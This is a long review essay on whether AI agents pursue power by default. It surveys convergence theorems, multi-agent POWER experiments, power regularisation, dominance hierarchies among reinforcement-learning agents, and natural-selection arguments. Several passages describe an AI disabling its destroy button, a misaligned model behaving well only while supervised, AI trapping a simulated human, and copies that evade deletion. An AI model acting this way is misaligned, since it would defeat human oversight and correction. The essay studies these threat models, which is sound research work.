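Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a more general version. His agents face a tree of decisions and chance events that ends in outcomes. They can value the outcomes in any way, and they maximise expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An agent's power at any point in the tree is the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it could still bring about. Tarsney supposes that an observer knows nothing about the agent's goals except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

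If one position offers every lottery that a second offers, plus some others, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept a small enough risk to get there. This gives some support to Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which it could usually also have had by surviving and doing nothing. Free information can't reduce an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it. Money and computing power come close to extending the range of lotteries in every direction.

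Gallow objects that such results can be trivially true. Gaining an ability without giving anything up never leaves an agent worse off, but the same is true of gaining a supply of birthday candles. Tarsney grants that the proofs are simple and that real choices rarely fit them, because almost every action rules out some option.

In his main negative result, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict these ordinary choices without some information about what the agents want. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two powers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, so it expects 1 from the first power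 and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It expects 1/3 from the first power and 1/2 from the second, so neither power is greater for agents in general.

Near-absolute power is an exception. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty would do at least about as well as it could in any other position, whatever its goal. Almost any agent would therefore have reason to seek such power, unless getting it meant giving up a great deal or the agent already expected to do very well without it. An agent surrounded by equals can't hope for anything like absolute power, and trying to get more is risky. For these reasons, Tarsney thinks that convergence may predict little in a world of many powerful agents.

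### Why useful does not mean pursued

Gallow tests the second claim directly by imagining a superintelligent agent with random desires and asking what it would choose. In a single choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. The right-hand branch at the fork had an advantage only because it led to a second choice.

He does find that the agent is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires and towards having more choices later. The first bias may work against self-improvement, since an agent can't easily predict what it will do once it is cleverer. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the second, arguing that an agent rationally pursuing a goal isn't required to keep it.

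The third bias looks most like power-seeking. Suppose a game offers one prize a day and ends when the agent takes one. The agent will probably let the first prize go, because its favourite is probably among the later ones. With four prizes, the choice is the same as in the fork example, and the agent waits three times in four. But Gallow shows that this bias can also lead an agent to risk its life. In another game, the agent can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and if it survives, it faces the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to stop.

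Tarsney's agents care only about where they end up, whereas Gallow's may also care how they get there. One of Gallow's agents may dislike a detour to gather resources, for example, even if the detour would help it finish the job. Tarsney's model presumably fits an AI system better if developers reward only the finished result during training, and Gallow's if they also reward good conduct along the way.

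One reply to the billionaire example is that a superintelligent agent would find little downside to acquiring power. Gallow answers that a downside is just something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about its desires. He is only partly right, because a more capable agent can often do the same thing faster and with less risk of failure, which helps with a great many goals. But being more capable doesn't make an agent mind less about breaking a rule it cares about.

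Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by counting goals. He would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. If we added blackmail and murder to his list of options, most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal. But his values weren't randomly shuffled, so listing more possible crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He argues that an AI system with a reasonable ability to learn values is in a similar position.

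Tarsney's argument assumes only that developers can't be very confident they have removed a default tendency before releasing a system, which is a weaker premise than random goals. In a reply that doesn't depend on counting, Ngo and colleagues argue that a system with a misaligned goal would behave well whenever it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, so training would reinforce the misaligned goal behind it. This argument is not a theorem, and it requires a system that already has such a goal and understands its situation. Thorstad's evidence on the other side is also limited. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, but a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do while working on a long task.

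His best technical objection is a case he calls Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. The swapping argument then favours going to Dreamland. At the fork, this is like replacing the one end state on the left with nine. The agent's favourite is then on the left nine times in twelve if it values each of the nine independently, but only one time in four if it sees no difference between them.

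The count therefore depends on which differences the agent cares about. The theorems can still be useful, because it is reasonable to expect that money will matter for more goals than the number of sheep one has counted. But this is an assumption about what agents want, and the theorems were meant to show what could be predicted without such an assumption.

### What greater ability adds

These results all vary the agent's goal, and none directly compares a more capable agent with a less capable one that has the same goal. Bostrom links capability to seeking power informally, arguing that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it.

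The fork illustrates his point. Suppose the agent sees the end state on the left but only some of the three on the right, and ignores any it hasn't seen. If it sees one of the three, it turns right half the time. If it sees two, it turns right two-thirds of the time, and if it sees all three, three-quarters of the time. The right side has three end states in every case, so the agent turns right more often only because it foresees more of them.

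Looking further ahead has a similar effect when power takes time to acquire. Suppose that the right corridor is *d* steps longer than the left. Turning right is then better with probability ¾ × γ^*d*:

| Extra steps to the larger branch | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 55% | 73% |
| 10 | 26% | 68% |
| 40 | 1% | 50% |

If the larger branch takes ten extra steps to reach, it is the better choice for most goals when the agent is patient, and the smaller branch is better when it isn't. Patience (γ) is part of what the agent wants, not a measure of its ability. But an agent that can't plan more than ten steps ahead will also miss distant rewards, however patient it is.

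Greater ability can also reduce power-seeking, as the incentive explanation predicts. With a γ of 0.9 and 40 extra steps, a planner that overlooked the delay would turn right 75% of the time, while one that noticed it would do so about 1% of the time. The models can't test the motive explanation, because they take the agent's goals as given, or the competition explanation, because they include no selection between agents. Greater ability could also bring near-absolute power within reach of an agent that previously had no chance of it, a possibility the fork leaves out.

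No theorem in this section shows that intelligence produces a desire for rank, and power in Tarsney's sense doesn't require rank. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, but none dominates the others. When agents want different things and won't defer, Tarsney expects one agent's power to come partly at the expense of another's, but he leaves open when an agent would gain by disempowering the rest.

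## Calculations of power when two agents share a world

POWER averages what an agent could obtain from a position if it played perfectly. When two agents share a world, perfect play for one depends on what the other does. The usual approach is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither agent would do better by changing its own policy alone. But many games have several. In Chicken, with the payoffs given earlier, the row player gets 4 in the equilibrium where it defects and the other player yields, and 1 in the equilibrium where the roles are reversed. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random and each gets 2 on average. The rules of the game don't determine which of these numbers should count as the row player's power.

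In a project that Turner supervised, Stavrianos took the players' strategies as given instead of assuming an equilibrium. He defined a player's power as the highest reward it could expect against the others' strategies, averaged over its possible goals. He proved that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their powers add up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only at an equilibrium.

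Suppose two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins a point from the second if the sides match and loses a point to the second if they don't. If both always show heads, the first can get 1 by continuing to show heads and the second can get 1 by switching to tails, so their powers add up to 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 0.

Stavrianos suggests that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter. The power they lose is the chance to exploit an opponent's mistakes, and they lose it without anyone wanting more power than before. The theorem covers only games of pure conflict, but a follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, hypothesises a more general relationship between scarcity and how far the players' goals agree.

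### A human who learns first

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, avoided the problem of multiple equilibria by having the agents learn in turn. They worked at Gladstone AI, a company Harris co-founded. One of their two programs stands for a human and the other for an AI that learns much faster. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a random goal for each agent, in the form of a reward function.
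2. Find the human's best policy while the AI moves at random, as if nobody had trained it yet.
3. Freeze the human's policy and find the AI's best policy against it.
4. Work out how much reward each agent then collects from every starting state, and average over many pairs of goals.

The human's POWER in state *s* is

POWERₕ(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over *R*ₕ and *R*ₐ of [*V*ₕ(*s* | πₕ, πₐ) − *R*ₕ(*s*)]

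Here *R*ₕ and *R*ₐ are the two reward functions, πₕ and πₐ are the policies from steps 2 and 3, and *V*ₕ is the total discounted reward the human collects when both agents follow those policies. The human's POWER is the future reward the human can expect from that state, averaged over the goals both agents might have. The AI's POWER has the same form, with *V*ₐ and *R*ₐ in place of *V*ₕ and *R*ₕ.

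The AI's policy is the best response to the human's, but the human keeps an earlier policy that is no longer the best response to the AI's. So the AI's POWER is the most it could get, as in the single-agent definition, while the human's POWER is only what the human gets by keeping that policy.

### A grid with 81 states

The first shared world was a three-by-three grid. Each agent could move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. Both could occupy the same cell, so there were 9 × 9 = 81 joint states.

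Harris and Suo summarise each experiment in an alignment plot. Each dot is one joint state, with the human's POWER on the horizontal axis and the AI's on the vertical axis. An upward slope means that states that are good for one agent tend to be good for the other, while a downward slope means that they tend to be bad for the other. The correlation summarises the slope but can hide local conflicts. For example, two friends building together in a computer game may benefit from most of each other's moves but still want the same block of gold.

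When the two agents have identical goals, the correlation is exactly 1, as it must be when they always receive the same reward at the same time. The human even has slightly more POWER when the AI is in the centre and the human is in a corner (0.921) than when their positions are swapped (0.914), because the AI is better at pursuing their common goal.

When the goals are unrelated, the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's is about −0.5. The human's POWER is highest when the human is in the centre and the AI is in a corner. Harris and Suo call this instrumental misalignment by default, because agents with unrelated goals still tend to value opposite states. The AI's POWER hardly depends on where the human stands, however, so the AI has little to gain from cornering the human. It gains from its own freedom of movement, which happens to lower the human's POWER.

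Harris and Suo then asked how similar the goals must be for the conflict to disappear, and found that the POWER correlation reaches zero at a goal correlation of about 0.2. This figure depends heavily on how they mixed identical and unrelated goals. At a goal correlation of 0.2, the AI has exactly the human's goals in one draw out of five and unrelated goals in the other four, so each state's POWER is a weighted average of its values in those two cases. Imperfect alignment usually means that an AI partly shares the human's goals. The experiment included no such AI, and the conflict might disappear at a higher or lower correlation if it had.

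### A maze where agents can block each other

The second world was a maze with 31 open cells, and therefore 961 joint states. Here the goals were always unrelated. Harris and Suo compared short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) with far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99), and then added a rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell, which leaves 930 states. The POWER correlations were:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
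|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents because agents next to each other limit each other's moves. In one pair of states, the human stands in the same place while the AI is either beside it in a corridor or farther away at a junction. Without blocking, the human has more POWER when the AI is in the corridor (0.680 against 0.653), where the AI has fewer moves. With blocking, an AI in the corridor cuts off one of the human's moves, so the human has more POWER when the AI is at the junction (0.651 against 0.640).

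For far-sighted agents, blocking made the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor, and an AI standing at its entrance can shut the human in. The AI's POWER is highest, and the human's is low, when the human is inside and the AI is close enough to block the entrance. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above 0.9. In a comment on the first post in the series, Harris adds that the AI would give up many of its own moves by standing at the entrance, so it values being able to block the corridor more than actually blocking it.

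This result gives some support to the conjecture by Turner and colleagues that far-sighted agents tend to gain resources at others' expense. But looking further ahead reduced the conflict when the agents could share a cell, and made no difference to the correlation when they couldn't. Harris had expected that far-sighted agents might compete more, because their POWER is concentrated in a few central cells.

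### How much of the conflict comes from the set-up

Even when the two agents' goals in these experiments are unrelated, each agent's rewards depend on where the other is. Harris and Suo draw a separate random reward for every joint state, so a goal in the small grid is a list of 81 numbers, one for each pair of positions. The human may want to be in the top-left cell when the AI is in the centre, but be indifferent to that cell when the AI is one step to the side. As they explain in a footnote, the human faces a completely different set of rewards whenever the AI moves.

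A one-step example shows how this leads to conflict. Suppose the human can move to either of two cells, and its reward for each pair of positions is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the AI has to stay still, the human can choose the larger of two rewards, which averages 2/3. If the AI can also move to either of two cells, and chooses for reasons unrelated to the human's goal, the human can only pick the cell with the higher average reward, and expects about 0.62. The AI, which knows what the frozen human will do, expects 1/2 if it has to stay still and 2/3 if it can choose.

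Giving the AI a choice therefore raised its POWER and lowered the human's, although neither tried to hinder the other. The AI's figures would be the same if the human had ten cells to choose from, which is why its POWER hardly depends on the human's position.

If each agent instead cares only about which cell it occupies, and the two can share a cell, neither can affect the other's reward. Each agent's POWER then depends only on its own position, and the correlation over the 81 states is exactly zero. The figure of −0.5 therefore depends entirely on the assumption that each agent cares where the other is.

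That assumption is sometimes reasonable, since a driver at a junction cares a lot about where the other cars are. But Harris and Suo's agents care as much about each other's position as about their own, which is probably more than most people care about what strangers do. The corridor result looks more robust, because a trapped human can't reach the cell they want even if they don't care where the AI is. However, all the published experiments used rewards for joint states, so they don't show how much conflict would come from blocking alone.

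Freezing the human's policy also matters, because the simulated human learned beside an AI that moved at random and never adapts afterward. A real person who had been shut in a corridor once would probably stay out of it. The simulated human also never retaliates, so the AI has no reason to avoid provoking it. Harris and Suo noticed in early tests that how the AI moves while the human is learning affects the results fairly strongly.

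The correlations also don't measure how large the effects are or how the agents behave. Moving the AI from the corridor to the junction reduced the human's POWER by only about 4%. The correlations count every state equally, including any that the agents would rarely visit, and Harris and Suo did not report how often the AI trapped the human. They describe their results as existence proofs drawn from a few experiments out of hundreds.

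The AI in these experiments always plays perfectly against the frozen human, so the experiments can't show whether a more capable AI would seek more power than a less capable one. They do show that a conflict over positions can arise without any motive for power, as the incentive explanation requires.

### Limiting the power of a partner

Another way to measure power is by how much harm one agent could do to another. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define agent *j*'s power over agent *i* as the reward *i* would lose if *j* took the worst possible action for one step and then resumed its normal behaviour. They trained agents to maximise their task reward minus λ times the power others have over them, a method they call power regularisation.

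In one of Li and Dennis's games, an agent can choose a safe action worth 2 or a risky action worth 3, which the other player can reduce to 0. The penalty lowers the risky action's value to 3 − 3λ, so the agent prefers the safe action when λ is above 1/3. Li and Dennis proved that every finite game has an equilibrium for any λ. Their proof treats the penalty as a small chance that an adversary takes over the partner's move for one step, which also gave them the idea for one of their two training methods.

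They tested both methods in a simulated kitchen where two cooks share the reward for every soup. Each cook has a distant private pot, and they share a closer one. The cooks make the most soups, nine, when one uses the shared pot and the other walks past it to a private pot. The cook who walks past could ruin the other's soup by dropping in the wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make eight soups and neither can ruin the other's.

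Agents trained only on the task learned the first plan. With λ at 0.25, the method that subtracts the penalty at every step reduced the task reward by about 10%, from 104.9 to 94.4, and each agent's power over the other by about 60%. In another version, mixing ingredients caused an explosion that took away 100,000 points, and agents trained with this method again gave up about 10% of the task reward to avoid the risk. The other method, which inserts occasional hostile moves during training, was less reliable in this version because those moves were so rare.

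The cooks had identical goals and still gained a great deal of power over each other as a by-product of working efficiently, so this was not power-seeking in the sense used here. The penalty teaches each agent to avoid depending on its partner, but not to give up its own power over others. An agent with selfish goals could still try to control everyone else under the same penalty. *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization* (2024) extends the method to agents whose communication is misaligned.

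*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) applies a similar worst-case measure to a person who takes advice from an AI. It defines her power as the value she can guarantee herself whatever messages the adviser sends. A highly influential adviser reduces this guarantee even if it always gives good advice. Harris and Suo instead measure only the human's average loss when the AI pursues its own goals.

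### Training an AI to protect human power

An AI built to increase one person's power may reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant, a user and a bystander in a grid of 25 cells with walls and movable boxes. The study measured empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions influence where it ends up, in this case three steps later. It counted the assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander had less empowerment than it would beside an assistant acting at random.

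Unlike Harris and Suo, they varied the assistant's capability, in the sense of what it could physically do. They also gave it one of two aims, to increase the user's empowerment or to work out the user's goal and help with that. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

| What the assistant can do | Aim: user's empowerment | Aim: user's inferred goal |
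|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not consistently do more harm. The assistant that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user, perhaps because those movements got in the way. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to stop the bystander. The 27% figure may be too favorable, because an assistant acting at random also freezes the bystander some of the time and is therefore an easier baseline to beat.

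Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the empowerment of both the user and the bystander. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward as a result.

Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an objective that covers everyone affected. The revised version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), avoids the equilibrium problem by giving the AI a fixed model of how people behave for each goal they might have. Unlike Harris and Suo's frozen human, the people in this model can react to what the AI has already done.

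They measure a person's power in bits by squaring the probability of achieving each possible goal, adding up the squares and taking the base-2 logarithm of the sum. Ignoring discounting, someone who is sure to achieve whichever of eight goals they choose has 3 bits. If each of the eight goals has a 50% chance of success, the squares add up to 2 and the person has 1 bit. The objective gives more weight to people with little power. At one setting, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one can make up for the other losing that bit.

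An AI with this objective might still seek power. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, Heitzig and Potham found that the AI usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end the help it gives people. They also suggest that an AI doing research for humans might gain more power than they do if it makes some findings that only it can understand.

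## Dominance hierarchies among agents trained by reinforcement learning

Harris and Suo's simulated human never adapted to the AI. When every agent in a group keeps learning, each one changes which actions bring the others the most reward, and a stable hierarchy can form. Much of the theory behind this comes from biologists trying to explain fights between animals.

### Why animals give way

Animals of the same species often settle a conflict without serious injury. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz thought they held back for the good of the species. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price argued that holding back can benefit the individual animal. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, credit them with the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy. Once nearly every animal in a population follows such a strategy, natural selection preserves it, because no rare alternative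 does better. Maynard Smith and Price's example was the strategy of fighting dangerously only if the opponent does, which probably owed something to Cold War theories of deterrence.

The best-known model of such conflicts is the simpler hawk–dove game. Two animals want a resource worth *V*. A hawk fights for it, while a dove displays but retreats if attacked. Two doves get *V*/2 each on average, and a hawk takes all of *V* from a dove. When two hawks meet, one wins *V* and the other suffers an injury that costs *C*. If a share *p* of the population plays hawk, the average payoffs are:

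- Hawk: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*
- Dove: (1 − *p*)*V*/2

If the value of the resource, *V*, is greater than the harm from injury, *C*, hawks always do better than doves and every animal ends up fighting. Otherwise, hawks and doves get equal payoffs when animals play hawk a fraction *p* = *V*/*C* of the time. For example, if the resource adds 2 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 10, selection leads to a population that plays hawk 20% of the time. When *V* is less than *C*, the payoffs have the same order as in Chicken.

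Natural selection in this model favours aggression only as long as it increases reproductive success. Doves are as self-interested as hawks, since they give way to avoid injury. The same reasoning explains why some animals fight to the death. When several honeybee queens emerge in one colony, only one can inherit it, so a queen gains nothing by retreating.

Real animals also differ in strength. Red deer stags roar at each other, then walk side by side, and lock antlers only if neither has backed down. Each stage is more demanding than the last but shows more reliably which stag would win, so long fights are mostly between well-matched opponents.

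A difference unrelated to strength, such as ownership, could also settle a contest. If every intruder retreats from every owner, an intruder that breaks the rule ends up in a harmful fight. In an early experiment on speckled wood butterflies, which perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor, a researcher netted the owner of a patch and released it after another male had moved in. The newcomer always won. In later observations, however, returning owners usually recaptured their patches. Leimar and McNamara think owners tend to win because they are stronger or value the place more. Conventions unrelated to strength or value may be rare in nature, but they are easy to create on a computer, where the contestants can be exactly equal.

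### Animals that learn and evolve

A hierarchy is harder to model than a single contest, because of winner and loser effects and because some animals react to fights they have watched. In 2021 the zoologist Olof Leimar modelled all this with simulated animals that learn by reinforcement, while natural selection adjusts how they learn. Leimar and Bshary (2022) extended the model in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*.

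The simulated animals live in groups, where each competes with seven others of the same sex in random pairs. In each round, an animal gets a rough impression of which of the two is stronger, then either acts aggressively or submits. If both are aggressive, they fight and both take damage. An animal one standard deviation stronger than its opponent takes 0.61 units of damage per round, and the opponent takes 1.65. Damage weakens an animal in later fights and makes it less likely to survive until it can breed.

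The animals learn by an actor-critic method. The critic estimates the reward from meeting a given opponent, and the actor sets how likely the animal is to be aggressive. When a round goes better than the critic estimated, the animal becomes more likely to repeat what it did. Some of this learning applies only to that opponent and some carries over to others, which produces winner and loser effects.

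Genes set how fast an animal learns, how much it generalises and how rewarding it finds aggression. At the end of each season the survivors reproduce, partly according to rank. Leimar and Bshary simulated this for many thousands of generations in populations of 32,000. They varied how many offspring depended on rank and how strongly the top ranks monopolised them, testing 12 combinations.

Hierarchies formed in all 12 cases, and most pairs settled which animal was dominant in their first contest. The correlation between rank and fighting ability was between 0.85 and 0.89, except when only the top animal gained from its rank. In those cases the correlation was between 0.75 and 0.80, because the order of the others mattered less.

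The benefits of rank determined which animals fought. When only the top animal gained from rank and most reproduction was shared equally, the weakest animals evolved to give up quickly after a loss, because they could still breed without rank and fighting put that at risk. When Leimar and Bshary removed all the costs of fighting, no hierarchy formed, because no animal had a reason to submit. In a later model, *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew* (2022), stronger competition within the group led dominant animals to interfere more with the mating or feeding of subordinates. These results fit the incentive explanation.

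The model also suggests how competition could produce something like a motive. The simulated animals learn from how rewarding aggression is to them, and natural selection adjusts that reward. They never learn that rank brings offspring. Leimar and Bshary matched animals that survived the season against new opponents of equal strength, in staged contests that had no effect on reproduction. The animals that had held the top ranks fought hardest. The competition explanation predicts roughly this, although the model assumes that animals can find aggression rewarding, and selection only sets how much. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) also found that biases in how learners value their actions evolve readily in models such as the hawk–dove game.

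Ability in Leimar and Bshary's model means strength in a fight. The model therefore can't show whether better learners seek more rank.

### Six agents playing Chicken

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, left out both evolution and differences in strength. In their game, Chicken Coop, a computer divides six agents into random pairs, and each pair plays one round of Chicken. An agent observes only a number that identifies its opponent. It sees no record of earlier rounds and no one's rank. With the row player's payoff first, the payoffs are:

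| | Other plays dove | Other plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| Hawk | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

Each agent had its own neural network and learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agents received only the payoffs in the table, with no extra reward for rank or aggression. Rachum and colleagues trained 300 separate populations, and agents played only against members of their own population. They counted agent A as dominant over agent B if A's rate of playing hawk against B was more than 55 percentage points higher than B's rate against A.

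The 300 populations settled into 248 different hierarchies. The most common ones appeared three times each, and only 17 of the 248 contained cycles.

Six agents make 15 pairs, and either agent in a pair can be dominant, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible hierarchies. Only 720 of these (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), or 2.2%, are linear. If a coin toss had decided each pair, about 7 of the 300 populations would have had a linear hierarchy. The 17 hierarchies with cycles account for at most 51 populations, so at least 249 had a linear one.

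The payoffs do not explain this, since each pair plays a separate game and nothing rewards the group for avoiding cycles. A likely reason is that each agent uses one network for all its opponents. If playing hawk earns more reward against one of them, training probably makes the agent slightly more likely to play hawk against the rest, which would amount to an unprogrammed winner effect.

Which agent ranked highest seems to have been arbitrary. If each hierarchy with cycles appeared once, and the order in each of the other 283 populations were drawn at random from the 720 possible linear orders, there would be about 234 different linear orders on average. Rachum and colleagues found 231.

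### Why equal agents become unequal

Suppose an agent's opponent plays hawk with probability *h*. Playing dove then earns the agent −2*h* on average, and playing hawk earns 5(1 − *h*) − 10*h* = 5 − 15*h*. These are equal when *h* is 5/13, or about 38%. If both agents play hawk with this probability, neither can do better by changing, and each earns about −0.77 per round on average.

Learning tends to upset this balance. Suppose agent A happens to play hawk half the time. B earns −1 on average by playing dove and −2.5 by playing hawk, so B learns to play dove more often. Once B plays hawk only 20% of the time, A earns 2 on average by playing hawk and −0.4 by playing dove, so A learns to play hawk even more often. A small chance difference early in training can grow in this way until A always plays hawk and B always plays dove. A then earns 5 and B earns −2, an average of 1.5.

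B would have been better off in the balanced state, but it can't get back there alone, because playing hawk against A would earn it −10. In a linear hierarchy of six, however, most agents dominate some opponents and yield to others:

| Opponents the agent dominates | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.6 |
| 0 | −2.0 |

Only the agent at the bottom does worse than it would if every pair kept to the balanced state.

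These payoffs favour inequality more than a game of Chicken requires. Two agents that always play dove earn 0 each, while a dominant agent and its subordinate earn an average of 1.5. In the version of Chicken given at the start, mutual cooperation paid more than the average from exploitation. Chicken Coop reverses this, so it does not meet Leibo and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma. Two agents could also average 1.5 each by taking turns, but agents that see only an opponent's number can't tell whose turn it is.

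### Recognising opponents and teaching newcomers

Rachum and colleagues then made it harder for agents to recognise each other by replacing the opponent's number with a random one in some rounds. They tried 11 levels of accuracy, from no useful information to perfect recognition, with 10 populations at each. The difference in aggression within pairs grew as agents recognised their opponents more accurately.

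Some inequality could persist even if agents couldn't recognize one another, as it did among Hobson and colleagues' simulated animals. If two of the six agents in Chicken Coop always play hawk and the other four always play dove, none of them gains by switching. Each hawk dominates all four doves, so one agent dominates the other in 8 of the 15 pairs. But an agent must recognize its opponents to dominate some and yield to others.

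Recognition is the only ability that varied in these experiments. Better recognition led to clearer dominance while the agents' rewards stayed the same, as the incentive explanation predicts. Recognition let the agents learn where aggression increased their rewards, so a stronger drive for rank is not needed to explain the result.

Rachum and colleagues also tested whether a hierarchy could outlast most of its members. They replaced some agents in a trained population with untrained ones, giving each newcomer the number of the agent it replaced. Only the newcomers learned after that. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of the relationships among the newcomers matched those in the original population, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

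The experienced agents were not part of those relationships, so they must have influenced them indirectly. A newcomer that both experienced agents yield to probably learns to be aggressive in general, and one that both attack probably learns to yield. If the experienced agents' treatment always decided which of two newcomers dominated, and chance decided between newcomers treated alike, an average of 75% of the relationships would match. The observed share is close to that, so the newcomers may have learned little more than how the two experienced agents treated them.

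Rachum and colleagues describe dominant agents as enforcing the hierarchy, because a subordinate that plays hawk against one receives −10. The dominant agent also receives −10. It need not be trying to punish the subordinate, since it keeps doing what usually earns it reward.

Rachum and colleagues also compared their agents with real animals. Hens in 14 groups of four tended to keep whatever rank they had reached, as did the agents in Chicken Coop. In 20 groups of 12 male mice, cycles were least common at the very top and bottom of the hierarchy, as they were in populations of 12 agents. The mouse comparison is weak evidence that the causes are the same, because the researchers chose the learning rate that made the agents most like the mice. In preliminary tests, higher learning rates produced unstable hierarchies, in which agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another.

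Chicken Coop contradicts part of Zador and LeCun's argument about natural selection. Its agents had not evolved by natural selection and had no built-in drive for rank, but they still formed hierarchies. The experiment doesn't show that they acquired an impulse to dominate, because dominance was advantageous in every version of the game. Testing for such an impulse would require moving the trained agents to a game where dominance brings no benefit and seeing whether they still played hawk. The experiment also doesn't show that more capable agents gain rank, because all six used the same learning method. Other researchers have varied the size of the network, which tests capability more directly.

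### Does natural selection act on AI?

*Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias* points out that the equations for actor-critic learning, a form of reinforcement learning, look rather like the Price equation, a standard description of natural selection. Actions that go with high reward become more likely, just as traits that go with many offspring become more common. But learning changes a single agent, whereas natural selection changes which agents exist.

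Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will undergo natural selection. He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. Individuals must vary, some variants must survive and spread better than others, and later generations must inherit the differences. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three because developers build many kinds, drop the less successful ones and copy features of the rest.

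Hendrycks gives the example of one company that tells its AI agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options and will sometimes make more money, so other companies copy it. Agents that break the law can then spread even if most developers would prefer honest ones.

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. People killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, which made most dogs docile. Boudry and Friederich therefore think it matters most who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to build, release and retire, so these systems are closer to domesticated animals than to wild ones. AI systems could still be dangerous, since people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems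 for how well they kill.

Hendrycks argues that competition leaves developers little choice about what to select. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became much safer despite competition, because of regulation and, for airlines, customers who cared about safety. They concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor, which makes its possible failures harder to list in advance, and that engineers understand it less well. The airline comparison also depends on customers knowing when something has gone wrong. Plane crashes are obvious, but a company may be satisfied with an agent that quietly breaks the law on its behalf.

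Another objection is that an AI system that understands how people select AI systems might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the system is already selfish, when natural selection was supposed to explain how it became selfish. That is a fair reply to a purely Darwinian argument, but selfish behaviour could first appear in training, as dominance did in Chicken Coop. Boudry and Friederich say they do not rule out other kinds of danger.

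They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human control and competing for money and computing power. In "Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral" (*Quillette*, 2026), Boudry finds it strange that people who worry about AI often neglect natural selection and rely instead on instrumental convergence, which he thinks rests on more doubtful assumptions.

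The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think this could happen soon. The abstract of their 2026 paper, reproduced in *The Living Library's Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. *TechRadar's Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports their warning that imperfect control would select for AI that escapes it. If people delete every copy they can find, only the copies that evade them will leave descendants.

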